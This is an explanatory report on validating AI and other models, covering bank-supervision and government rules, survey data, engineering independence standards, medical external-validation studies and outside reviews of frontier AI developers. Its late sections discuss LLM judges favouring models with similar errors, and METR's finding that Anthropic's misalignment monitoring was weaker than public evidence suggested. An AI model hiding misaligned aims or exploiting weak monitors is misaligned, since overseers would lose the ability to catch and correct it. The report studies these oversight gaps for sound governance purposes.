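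SR 26-2 also covers none of the lender's three tools, because it excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software. The agencies say a bank should use its own risk management to decide how to govern tools outside the guidance. The lender could follow the same principles voluntarily, but the agencies don't ask it to in SR 26-2.

E-23 would probably cover all three if the lender were a Canadian bank. OSFI counts methods based on judgement as models, and choosing which words suggest that a borrower is in danger takes judgement. It expects an independent review when an institution develops or modifies a model, when performance breaches a threshold, when the data changes significantly, and at intervals that depend on the risk. The institution mostly decides what the review contains, because OSFI lists what it "may include". Two banks could therefore both follow E-23 and still test similar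 tools quite differently.

The life cycle controls in Singapore's new guidelines matter most for validation, and Digital Policy Alert gives their date as 7 October 2028. In the November 2025 draft, these controls included testing in proportion to risk and an independent review before deployment, according to Baker McKenzie. The draft did not treat tools that only follow predefined rules as AI, so it would not have covered the word list.

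Under MAS's final guidelines, financial institutions are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver even when a third party developed or runs it, as reported in CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A lender in Singapore could not excuse wrongly refusing a loan by blaming the model's supplier. MAS does allow firms to tailor their approach to their risk profiles, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), so the lender would have some freedom in how it checked the model.

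MAS published a handbook with case studies in March 2026, which firms can use if they want more detail than the guidelines offer. According to Digital Policy Alert, a consortium including banks, insurers and capital market firms helped develop it.

### Rules for governments and in the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, is more specific about what each level requires. A Level I system needs no peer review. At Levels II and III, the department must consult at least one qualified expert, such as someone from a university, another government body or a specialist contractor. At Level IV, it must consult at least two. The department must also publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

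The levels also limit what a system may do. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. If the lender were a federal department and its assistant were at Level III, the assistant could not refuse an application by itself, however much it had been tested. This makes the deduction for mitigation measures in Canada's questionnaire matter more, because a system that drops from Level III to Level II no longer needs a person to make each decision.

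The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, uses only two categories. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, human oversight, a way for people to appeal, and an impact assessment with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool. An agency that cannot see a supplier's code or data can test the tool by querying it and observing the outputs. If a high-impact tool does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it or get a waiver.

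A rule with two categories is easy to remember, but it makes a lot depend on one judgement. An agency that decides a tool is just below the threshold does not have to follow any of the minimum practices, whereas a Canadian department that scores a system slightly too low usually skips only some of the checks.

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the provider, the firm that develops an AI system or places it on the market under its own name. Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, including judging a person's creditworthiness, the provider does this assessment itself, so a lender that built its own assistant could be both developer and assessor. Lawyers could also argue over whether a decision on hardship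 relief is a judgement of creditworthiness.

The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

### What banks report doing

The most detailed recent figures on banks' practice come from ProSight (2026), a financial industry association that surveys model risk professionals every year. Its latest survey predates SR 26-2, issued in April, so the answers describe banks working under the 2011 guidance.

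Practice for the riskiest models is fairly consistent. More than 75% of institutions review their Tier 1 models every year, and about three in four give them a full independent validation at least every two years. These models mostly estimate future credit losses or help manage a bank's assets and liabilities, which fits a system that developed around financial risk. Validators may therefore have little experience with tools that decide how to treat individual customers.

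The figures for lower tiers are less clear. More than half of respondents review every tier every 12 months. ProSight's report says in one passage that about 30% do not validate their lowest-risk models, but in another that nearly a third do not validate them on a calendar schedule. A bank without a schedule may still validate a model whenever it changes, so the share of banks that never validate their lowest tier could be well below 30%.

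ProSight does not give the number of respondents either. If 50 banks had answered, a result of 42% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if the banks were a random sample. Differences of a few points between years probably mean little.

Banks also have trouble getting vendors to explain their models. Only 2% of respondents said vendors do very or extremely well at describing the parts of a model that customers cannot see. Almost half said no more than 10% of their vendors carry out independent validation and provide evidence of it. When a vendor falls short, 54% of institutions issue a validation finding and 49% reconsider the model's risk rating, but only 14% stop using the vendor. In the past three years, 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over such problems.

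Will Kutteh, who directs the ProSight group behind the survey, attributes this to the cost of building models in-house. The finding suggests that a lender should not count on a supplier's paperwork when planning a validation. The best time to demand test results and notice of changes is probably before signing the contract, when the lender can still choose another supplier.

### AI outside the model inventory

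The way a bank classifies an AI system appears to make a large difference to whether anyone validates it.

| Where the bank records the AI system | Validation, according to ProSight |
|---|---|
| As a model | 87% of institutions validate at least sometimes |
| As a non-model tool | 60% never validate, 40% sometimes do |
| In a separate AI inventory | 42% never validate, 38% only sometimes do |

In the 2026 survey, 59% of respondents recorded AI systems in a separate inventory from other models, up from 14% a year earlier. Some of that increase could come from a different mix of respondents, but it is too large to dismiss. A separate inventory can be sensible because AI systems need different details on file, such as the version of the rented model and the actions the system can take. It becomes a problem when the bank's validation policy still applies only to the original inventory.

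The 42% figure may overstate the problem. Only 29% of respondents were operating and monitoring any AI use within a well-structured system of governance, so some of the unvalidated entries may be trials or plans that do not affect anyone yet. Others may be low-risk tools like the summariser, which need little validation. ProSight did not report the tiers of these systems, so it is unclear how many resemble the hardship assistant.

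Other answers are more concerning. Some 44% of respondents said they do not monitor or test individual AI uses, and another 31% do so only when a need arises. The most common check was having a person review the AI's output, which 71% of institutions did. Only 22% tested whether outputs were reasonable, 10% measured how often the AI made things up, and 6% tested for bias or unfairness.

Human review is a control that can stop individual mistakes, but by itself it provides little evidence about the tool. If reviewers recorded each correction they made to a summary, the bank would get a rough error rate with almost no extra work, although it would still miss the errors that reviewers overlook. The hardship assistant has no human reviewers, so a lender that depended on this method would have no check on it.

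### Do banks check low-risk tools too much?

Banks have long complained that supervisors make them spend too much effort on models that could do little harm. The survey partly supports this complaint, since more than half of the institutions still gave every tier the yearly review that the 2011 guidance called for. Respondents at banks of all sizes also told ProSight that they had fewer staff than they would ideally have, and 69% named cost and 55% named talent as obstacles to expanding validation. Model risk professionals have an interest in bigger teams, but the shortage is plausible.

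Suppose a full validation takes 40 working days, and the lender spends two days a year reviewing each of its 40 low-tier tools. Those reviews take 80 days a year, enough for two full validations. If the lender has a backlog of high-tier tools, it would almost certainly do better to spend that time validating them.

Regular reviews are still useful because they are one of the few occasions when someone might notice that a tool is in the wrong tier or has acquired a new use. In the survey, 82% of respondents said a review can lead to a new finding, and 68% said reviews sometimes lead to revalidation. ProSight does not break these figures down by tier, so it is unclear how often a review of a low-risk model turns up anything useful.

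The lender could keep most of the benefit with much less work. If checking a tool's usage records against its approved use took half an hour, checking all 40 would take 20 hours a year. The lender could then fully review a few tools picked at random. Several years of reviews that found no problems would be evidence that the light checks were enough, but if a review found another case like the credit committee's notes, the lender would know to check more thoroughly.

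The agencies partly accepted the banks' complaint. According to the Federal Reserve, they based the 2026 revision on industry feedback as well as supervisory experience and advances in technology. Letting banks simply monitor immaterial models should free up validators' time, but it also makes the bank's own initial decision that a model is immaterial more important.

### The gap left by excluding generative AI

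Critics of SR 26-2 have the opposite concern, that it omits the tools that most need attention, generative and agentic AI. A bank could follow the guidance fully and have no validation plan for either. In ProSight's survey, 75% of institutions used generative AI, more than any other kind of AI. Only 11% used agentic AI, but these tools can act without waiting for a person.

The agencies excluded the technology because they consider it too new and fast-moving, and this reason has some merit. Guidance written around quantitative estimates could lead banks to produce impressive documents about a language model's theory when they would learn more by testing the model on their own cases. Banks were already moving AI into separate inventories before April 2026, so the exclusion did not start that practice. Banks also remain responsible for unsafe practices despite the exclusion.

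However, supervisors can include generative AI without prescribing how to test it. OSFI and MAS both did so by setting general principles and leaving the methods to each firm. The US agencies could have done the same, especially as SR 26-2 is not enforceable and so would hardly have committed banks to the wrong tests. The OCC's framework of November 2026 only partly fills the gap, since it creates no new requirements. Neither the Canadian nor the Singaporean rules take effect until 2027, so it will be some time before it is clear how well their approach works.

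## What makes validation independent, and when it is worth having

Under the lender's requirements, independent validators review the hardship assistant, and a developer from another team reviews the credit committee's record. Neither reviewer built the tool being reviewed, but the developer may share a manager and a budget with the people who did. Independence varies in kind and degree, and a more independent review usually costs more.

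### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. It sets its requirements by integrity level, which works much like a risk tier (IEEE, 2025).

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on Space Shuttle software from the early 1990s, describes three kinds of independence. Reviewers are technically independent if they had no part in development, form their own view of the problem and use their own tools. They are managerially independent if they answer to a different organisation from the developers and decide for themselves what to test, how to test it and which problems to pursue. They are financially independent if someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so that nobody can weaken the review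 by diverting its funds.

Validators can easily lose technical independence by accident. The lender's validators might write their own test cases but score them with the building team's script. If the script skips any refusal that the assistant words as a request to apply again later, both teams will miss those refusals. The National Academies accepted that teams often share tools that would be impractical to build twice, and advised reviewers to run extra tests on those tools.

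A reviewer can also have one kind of independence without another. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the center's director. But the program partly funded the office's reviews, so the office was not financially independent.

### From a colleague to a public body

A firm can move the reviewer further from the developer in steps.

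| Reviewer | At the lender | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague outside the project | A developer from another team | Partly technical | Shares managers and habits with the developers |
| Separate team | Validators who report to the head of risk | Technical and managerial | Has the same employer, which wants to launch |
| Outside firm | A consultancy that the risk committee hires | All three, if the developers neither choose nor pay it | Has to learn the business, and may want repeat work |
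| Public body | A supervisor or government testing institute | Usually all three | Has time for only a few tools |

The National Academies describe a very strict arrangement on the US Navy's Trident submarine program, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. At the other extreme, some reviewers worked alongside the developers, used the same checklists and reported to the same managers. The Academies thought such reviewers could "only barely" count as independent.

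The US Air Force told the National Academies that findings took longer to reach developers when reviewers were further from the daily work. In-house reviewers also cost less because they already know the system.

Safety standards therefore require more independence as the consequences of failure grow. IEC 61508, the standard for automatic protection systems, bases the assessor's required independence on the safety integrity level, according to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*. At level 1, an independent person is enough. At level 2, an independent person is still acceptable, but a separate department is preferable. Level 3 requires at least a separate department and preferably a separate organisation, and level 4 requires a separate organisation.

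Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted these rules for mining equipment and listed other reasons to choose a more independent assessor, including a complex or novel design, new technology, and a lack of experience with similar systems. Most of these reasons would apply to the hardship assistant even if its mistakes were less serious.

Omron, which makes industrial automation equipment, explains that an in-house unit can count as a separate organisation if its management and resources are separate from the developers'. A small company, by contrast, may have to look outside even for an independent person.

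According to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), many firms discover that their assessors are not independent enough only late in a project, when the assessors may already be part of the delivery team. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but its advice to settle assessor independence during planning is sensible and costs almost nothing to follow.

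DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, sets independence requirements separately for each objective. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, counts 8 objectives that need independence at Level C, 21 at Level B and 33 at Level A. Other published counts are slightly lower but also rise from Level C to Level A. Research for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, identifies the 13 objectives that first need independence at Level B. They include showing that the algorithms are accurate and that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

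The aim of independence is to stop one person's misunderstanding from affecting both the software and the check on it. According to the standard's official companion document, as summarised in LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, this requires a different person, or sometimes a suitable tool, but not a different company or reporting line. For example, the programmer who writes a piece of code cannot also write the tests of its detailed requirements.

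Aviation may be able to manage with so little separation inside companies because they also need a regulator's approval. In the EU that regulator is EASA, whose *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* tells applicants who use the standard to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* requires independent checks for human spaceflight, projects that cost over $1 billion and some smaller high-priority missions. A dedicated NASA facility normally does this work.

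AI tools rarely get this kind of review. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most had relatively good institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance, so a lender is unlikely to find a public body that will test its hardship assistant.

### Rigour or structure?

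Bank supervisors differ on how separate validation needs to be from development. The Federal Reserve states in its 2026 guidance that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. OSFI expects the review to be independent of development, but the reviewers can be the institution's own staff.

The Federal Reserve and OSFI are closer in practice than this suggests. The Federal Reserve still wants challenge from people independent enough to stay objective, and it warns of conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. OSFI does not specify who reviewers should report to. The main disagreement is whether a thorough review by people close to the development team can be enough.

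The best argument for the Federal Reserve's position is that skill is scarce. Suppose only three people at the lender understand how language models fail, and all three helped build the assistant. A separate team without that knowledge would probably work through a checklist and approve the tool. A bank can also easily redraw its organisation chart without finding any flaws in the tool. If supervisors reward organisational separation, banks may spend money on it that could have paid for testing.

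There is also a good argument for OSFI's position, which is that rigour is hard to see from outside. The lender's risk committee can find out in minutes who a validator reports to, but it would have to repeat much of the review to learn how thorough the validator was. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch could leave out an awkward test, and the report might look just as complete. Even honest developers have trouble checking their own work. If they misread the relief policy when writing the assistant's instructions, they will probably misread it again when reviewing them. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) calls validation of this kind "a recipe for failure", although it is about simulation software.

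Skill has to come first, since a reviewer who cannot recognise a flaw is no use, however independent. But OSFI's requirement seems better for high-tier tools, because it is modest and guards against reviewers who could find a flaw but would prefer not to. The lender could meet it by keeping one of its three experts out of the project from the start, or by hiring an outsider. For low-tier tools, the Federal Reserve's flexibility makes more sense, because a careful check by a colleague takes little effort and the possible loss is small.

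### When an independent review pays

A rough calculation can show whether an independent review is worth its cost. The review pays when

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that a serious flaw survives the developers' testing, and d is the added chance that an independent reviewer finds it, compared with whatever review the tool would otherwise get. L is the loss if nobody finds the flaw before release, and C is the cost of the review, including delay.

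For the hardship assistant, suppose p is 0.1, d is 0.4, and a serious flaw would cause wrongful refusals for eight in every 1,000 applicants for a year before anyone noticed. That would be 1,600 wrongful refusals, so L is $8 million. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.4 × $8 million, or $320,000. If 40 days of validators' time cost $60,000 and launching a month late costs another $60,000, C is $120,000 and the review is clearly worthwhile.

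A full validation would not be worth its cost for the summariser. If the tool's worst likely flaw would cost $50,000, the same p and d give a benefit of $2,000, which would pay for little more than a day of a validator's time. For the credit committee's official record, a possible loss of $500,000 would give a benefit of $20,000, enough for about 13 days' work but not for a full validation.

These results depend heavily on p and d, which nobody knows well. The table shows the expected benefit of reviewing the assistant under different assumptions.

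| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02 | $16,000 | $64,000 | $96,000 |
| p = 0.1 | $80,000 | $320,000 | $480,000 |
| p = 0.3 | $240,000 | $960,000 | $1,440,000 |

The benefit exceeds $120,000 in only five of the nine cases. The lender could estimate p from its own history, but that would not narrow the range much. If 2 of its last 20 tools turned out to have serious flaws, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Any flaws not yet noticed would make the true figure higher.

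The lender could estimate d by planting faults in a copy of the assistant and keeping the ones the developers' tests miss. If independent validators found six of ten such faults and the building team's reviewer found two, d would be about 0.4. Ten faults is a small sample, though, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

The values of p and d often don't need to be precise. With L at $8 million, the $120,000 review is worth its cost whenever p × d is above 0.015. Someone who believes that p is 0.1 only has to judge whether independence raises the chance of finding a flaw by more than 15 percentage points. For the summariser, the review would not be worth $120,000 even if a flaw were certain to exist and the reviewer were certain to find it.

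The same calculation helps in choosing between reviewers. Suppose an outside firm would raise d from 0.4 to 0.45 but cost $250,000 instead of $120,000. The lender would pay an extra $130,000 for an extra expected benefit of $40,000, so its own validators would be the better choice. If L were much higher, the outside firm would be worth the extra cost, which is roughly the logic behind the steps in IEC 61508.

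The formula leaves out some benefits. L covers only the lender's redress, not the borrower's own losses. The Air Force believed that the mere presence of a capable review team encouraged developers to work more carefully. If so, a good review team lowers p and then finds fewer flaws, which could lead managers to cut the team even though it is working.

The lender can reduce delay more easily than any other part of C. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The lender could let the assistant grant relief straight away but have a person decide every application it would refuse. Borrowers would get most of the benefit of a quick launch, and the assistant could not wrongly refuse anyone during validation.

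### Access, money and standing

A formally independent validator may still be unable to do the job, and with a rented model the most common obstacle is lack of access. The Federal Reserve's guidance lets either internal or outside parties validate a vendor's product, but neither can examine what the vendor withholds. Validators who rely on the vendor's own test results inherit its choice of tests and its mistakes. ProSight's survey suggests that few vendors can offer evidence from an independent validation instead.

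Validation is also less independent when the developer pays for it. Virginia Tech's *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)* requires an independent third party to evaluate the university's riskiest technology projects, but the organisation developing the project pays the full cost. NASA has a milder version of this problem. If its central program cannot afford to review a project that needs independent checks, the project must pay for them itself or obtain a waiver, even though NASA's principles call for a separately controlled budget.

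A reviewer who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to report favorable findings. The developer can still fund the review if someone else controls the money. At the lender, the risk committee could charge the hardship department a fixed fee, choose the validators itself and pay them the same amount whatever they conclude.

Standing also affects the benefit, because d should count only the findings that lead to action. If the hardship department could overrule half of the serious findings, d would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the benefit from $320,000 to $160,000. If it could overrule three-quarters, the benefit would be $80,000, and the lender would do better not to commission the review.

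The National Academies recommended that reviewers present their findings to the developers and to senior managers at the same time. This makes it harder for a developer to soften or hide a finding before senior managers hear of it. The lender could also require the risk committee to sign off whenever the owner rejects a serious finding.

### Shared blind spots

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. The National Academies thought in-house reviewers were especially likely to miss what the developers had missed, because the two groups shared an organisation and culture.

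The classic experiment is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Some engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on each answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were unrelated.

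The result shows that keeping people apart does not make their errors independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everyone, and an ambiguous specification can mislead all its readers in the same way. If the lender's relief policy is unclear about seasonal workers, for example, the developers and validators may both misread it. The students wrote programs rather than reviewing them, so the result does not directly measure how often a validator misses a developer's mistake.

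Language models have similar problems. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Renting a second model from another supplier therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

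This matters because firms increasingly use one model to grade another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, so their exact figures may no longer hold, but the trend gives little reason to think the problem has gone away.

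Suppose the assistant makes 200 wrongful refusals a year, and the lender uses a grading model that misjudges 10% of applications overall. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the grader would miss about 20 of the wrongful refusals. If the grader shared half of the assistant's mistakes, it would miss 100, even though its overall error rate could still be 10%.

The lender should therefore test the grader on refusals that experienced staff have already found to be wrong, instead of relying on its average accuracy. Checks that work differently from a language model also help. For example, an ordinary program could flag every refused borrower whose recorded income is below the policy's threshold.

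### Outside checks on frontier developers

Independent validation is especially hard to arrange at the companies that build the most advanced models, because they hold most of the information a reviewer would need. Many of them publish safety frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks.

The frameworks' commitments to outside review were limited in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 provided for third-party evaluation of a model's capabilities if the company thought a release warranted it and an evaluation was available and feasible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to a third-party review about once a year, which would assess whether it had followed its own procedures but not whether its conclusions about safety were right.

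*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It concluded that mechanisms for independent oversight were "largely absent". Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. The scores reflect written commitments, so a company that does more than it promises would score too low.

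Written commitments still matter because some laws now refer to them. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But if a company commits to outside evaluation and reserves the right to decide when it is needed, a violation would be hard to prove.

The US government has since obtained a broader commitment. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and to hire external auditors to do the same by 31 December. The agreement sets dates for an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. Faisal adds that it carries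 no penalties for missing a deadline.

These auditors would be closer to independent validators than to a bank's internal auditors, because they would monitor the models themselves. An outside firm should bring a fresh view, and it could give all six companies a second check whether or not they think they need one.

But the companies will do the hiring, so the auditors will depend financially on the firms they monitor unless someone else controls their appointment and fees. They will also need access to unreleased models, the freedom to choose their own tests, and a way to get a release changed. The start may be difficult because the companies have to hire their auditors before the control standards are due. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates for those standards and for board reviews follow in January.

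If the lender's supplier is one of the six, a good auditor might find a dangerous fault in the rented model that the lender could not have found from outside. The lender would still have to validate its own use of the model.

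## What independent validators have found

The six companies' auditors will be worth hiring only if outsiders find faults that developers miss. Medicine has the most evidence on this, because researchers often test commercial tools on their own hospital's patients. The tools usually perform worse in these tests than the developers reported.

There are two main explanations. Developers may judge their own work too favourably, or the new patients may differ from those whose records the developers used. An independent validator is a good remedy for biased evaluation. Developers could address differences between patients themselves by testing on data from more places.

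### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

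Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays, as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues recount in *RISED* (2026). Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in about 180 stays, including only 22 or so of those 66.

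*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for five tools.

| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
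| Readmission model | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed-appointment model | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The outside figures are lower for all five tools, but by very different amounts. The deterioration index, which predicts that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care, did almost as well as Epic reported, which is some evidence that Epic doesn't routinely exaggerate its results. Patel and colleagues point out that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, so the true gaps could be larger than those in the table.

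### How much depends on the patients

One team tested the sepsis model at nine hospitals and got AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Because the same team did all nine evaluations, its attitude to Epic can hardly explain the spread. Differences in patients and local practice probably explain most of it. Even the highest of the nine AUCs was below the lowest in Epic's range. Either Epic tested the model at three unusually favourable sites, or something about its method raised the figures.

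For the end-of-life index, about half of the gap between Epic's AUC and those from outside studies seems to come from the choice of patients. Two of the three outside studies included only people with cancer and got AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71. Patients are harder to rank by their risk of dying when most of them are seriously ill. The third study covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and got 0.82, much closer to Epic's 0.89.

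A model that predicts heavy bleeding after childbirth had a similar problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that its AUC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries from outside its original data, and rose to 0.75 after they refitted it to local data. Refitting changed the model but not the evaluator, so the improvement suggests that much of the original loss in performance came from differences between hospitals.

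Such losses are common in radiology. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that read medical images. On outside data, 70 of them were less accurate than on data from the original source. The loss was at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and at least 0.10 for 21, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer can run this kind of test itself with scans from another hospital, so the review is better evidence for testing on unfamiliar data than for independent validation.

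The same could happen with the lender's assistant. If the supplier tested its language model mostly on salaried borrowers, the assistant may do worse with people who have irregular incomes, even if the supplier was honest.

### How much depends on the measure

Developers also choose what counts as success. The first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as one of its warning signs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a possible reason for the model's poor results elsewhere. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection, so the model could get credit for predicting what the staff already knew.

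The same model can have very different AUCs on the same patients, depending on how its predictions are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), which covers 31,951 hospital stays, the second version of Epic's model had an AUC of 0.86 with one result per patient but 0.62 with every prediction counted separately. That gap is larger than the one between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

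Both measures are valid. A single result per patient suits a hospital that wants a list of people to watch, while a result for each prediction is more useful to nurses who must respond to every alert. But developers have little reason to question a measure that makes their tool look good, so the choice of measure can introduce bias even when no one is dishonest.

The lender's hardship department might count a refusal as correct if staff reversed it after a complaint, because the borrower eventually got relief. A validator could reasonably count it as wrong. The two should agree on the measure before either sees results.

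### When outsiders confirmed the developer's figures

Epic released the second version of the model in 2022, having changed its method and let hospitals adjust the model to their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the independent results largely agreed with the developer's.

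They also ran the first version in the background on the same patients, and it scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Because the evaluators, patients and definition of sepsis were the same, the improvement probably came from the model. All four health systems had adjusted the new model to their own patients, which may be why the gap between Epic's results and those of outside evaluators closed. But Epic also changed its method at the same time, so the study cannot show which change mattered more.

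The independent validators found problems that the AUC did not show. When they set the model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

On Epic's advice, the study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. Validators should check which cases a developer's figures leave out, because a loan assistant that looks accurate on complete applications may be much less accurate for borrowers who cannot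 find their payslips.

### When designers test their own instruments

Studies of violence-risk instruments offer more direct evidence on whether results depend on who does the testing. Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals use these checklists to judge how likely someone is to become violent. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (2013), Singh, Grann and Fazel reviewed 83 studies and compared those by an instrument's own designers with the rest.

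The diagnostic odds ratio compares the odds of a high-risk rating among people who later became violent with the odds among people who did not. It averaged 6.2 in the designers' studies and 3.1 in the independent ones. For an instrument that is equally accurate for both groups, these ratios correspond to rating about 71% and about 64% of people correctly.

The designers may have chosen favourable analyses or left disappointing studies unpublished. They may also have trained the raters better or studied the kinds of people their instrument suited best, in which case the higher accuracy was real but an ordinary prison still could not count on it. None of the 25 studies by an instrument's designers or translators declared that role as a conflict of interest, which made it harder for readers to allow for possible bias.

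### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evidence from frontier AI is thinner, and much of it concerns a single developer. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a news article about the report.

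Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with three linked claims: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm if such misalignment existed.

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought on balance that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

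Agreement on these grounds may not last, because each more capable model weakens the main reason for it. Similarly, if the lender's validators approved the assistant mainly because it could pause repayments for only one month, letting it pause them for a year would require a new review.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public. Those examples led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public version would probably have had too much confidence in the monitoring. This supports giving reviewers access as much as it supports making them independent, since an employee with the same documents could have reached the same view, though perhaps not published it.

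The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret because the public may never hear about the ones a developer blocks.

METR (2026) had found a more basic mistake in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed people about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Both sides looked at the same survey, so different data cannot explain this disagreement. The miscount favoured Anthropic's conclusion, but a single mistake is weak evidence of bias.

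METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which suggests that the review had some influence.

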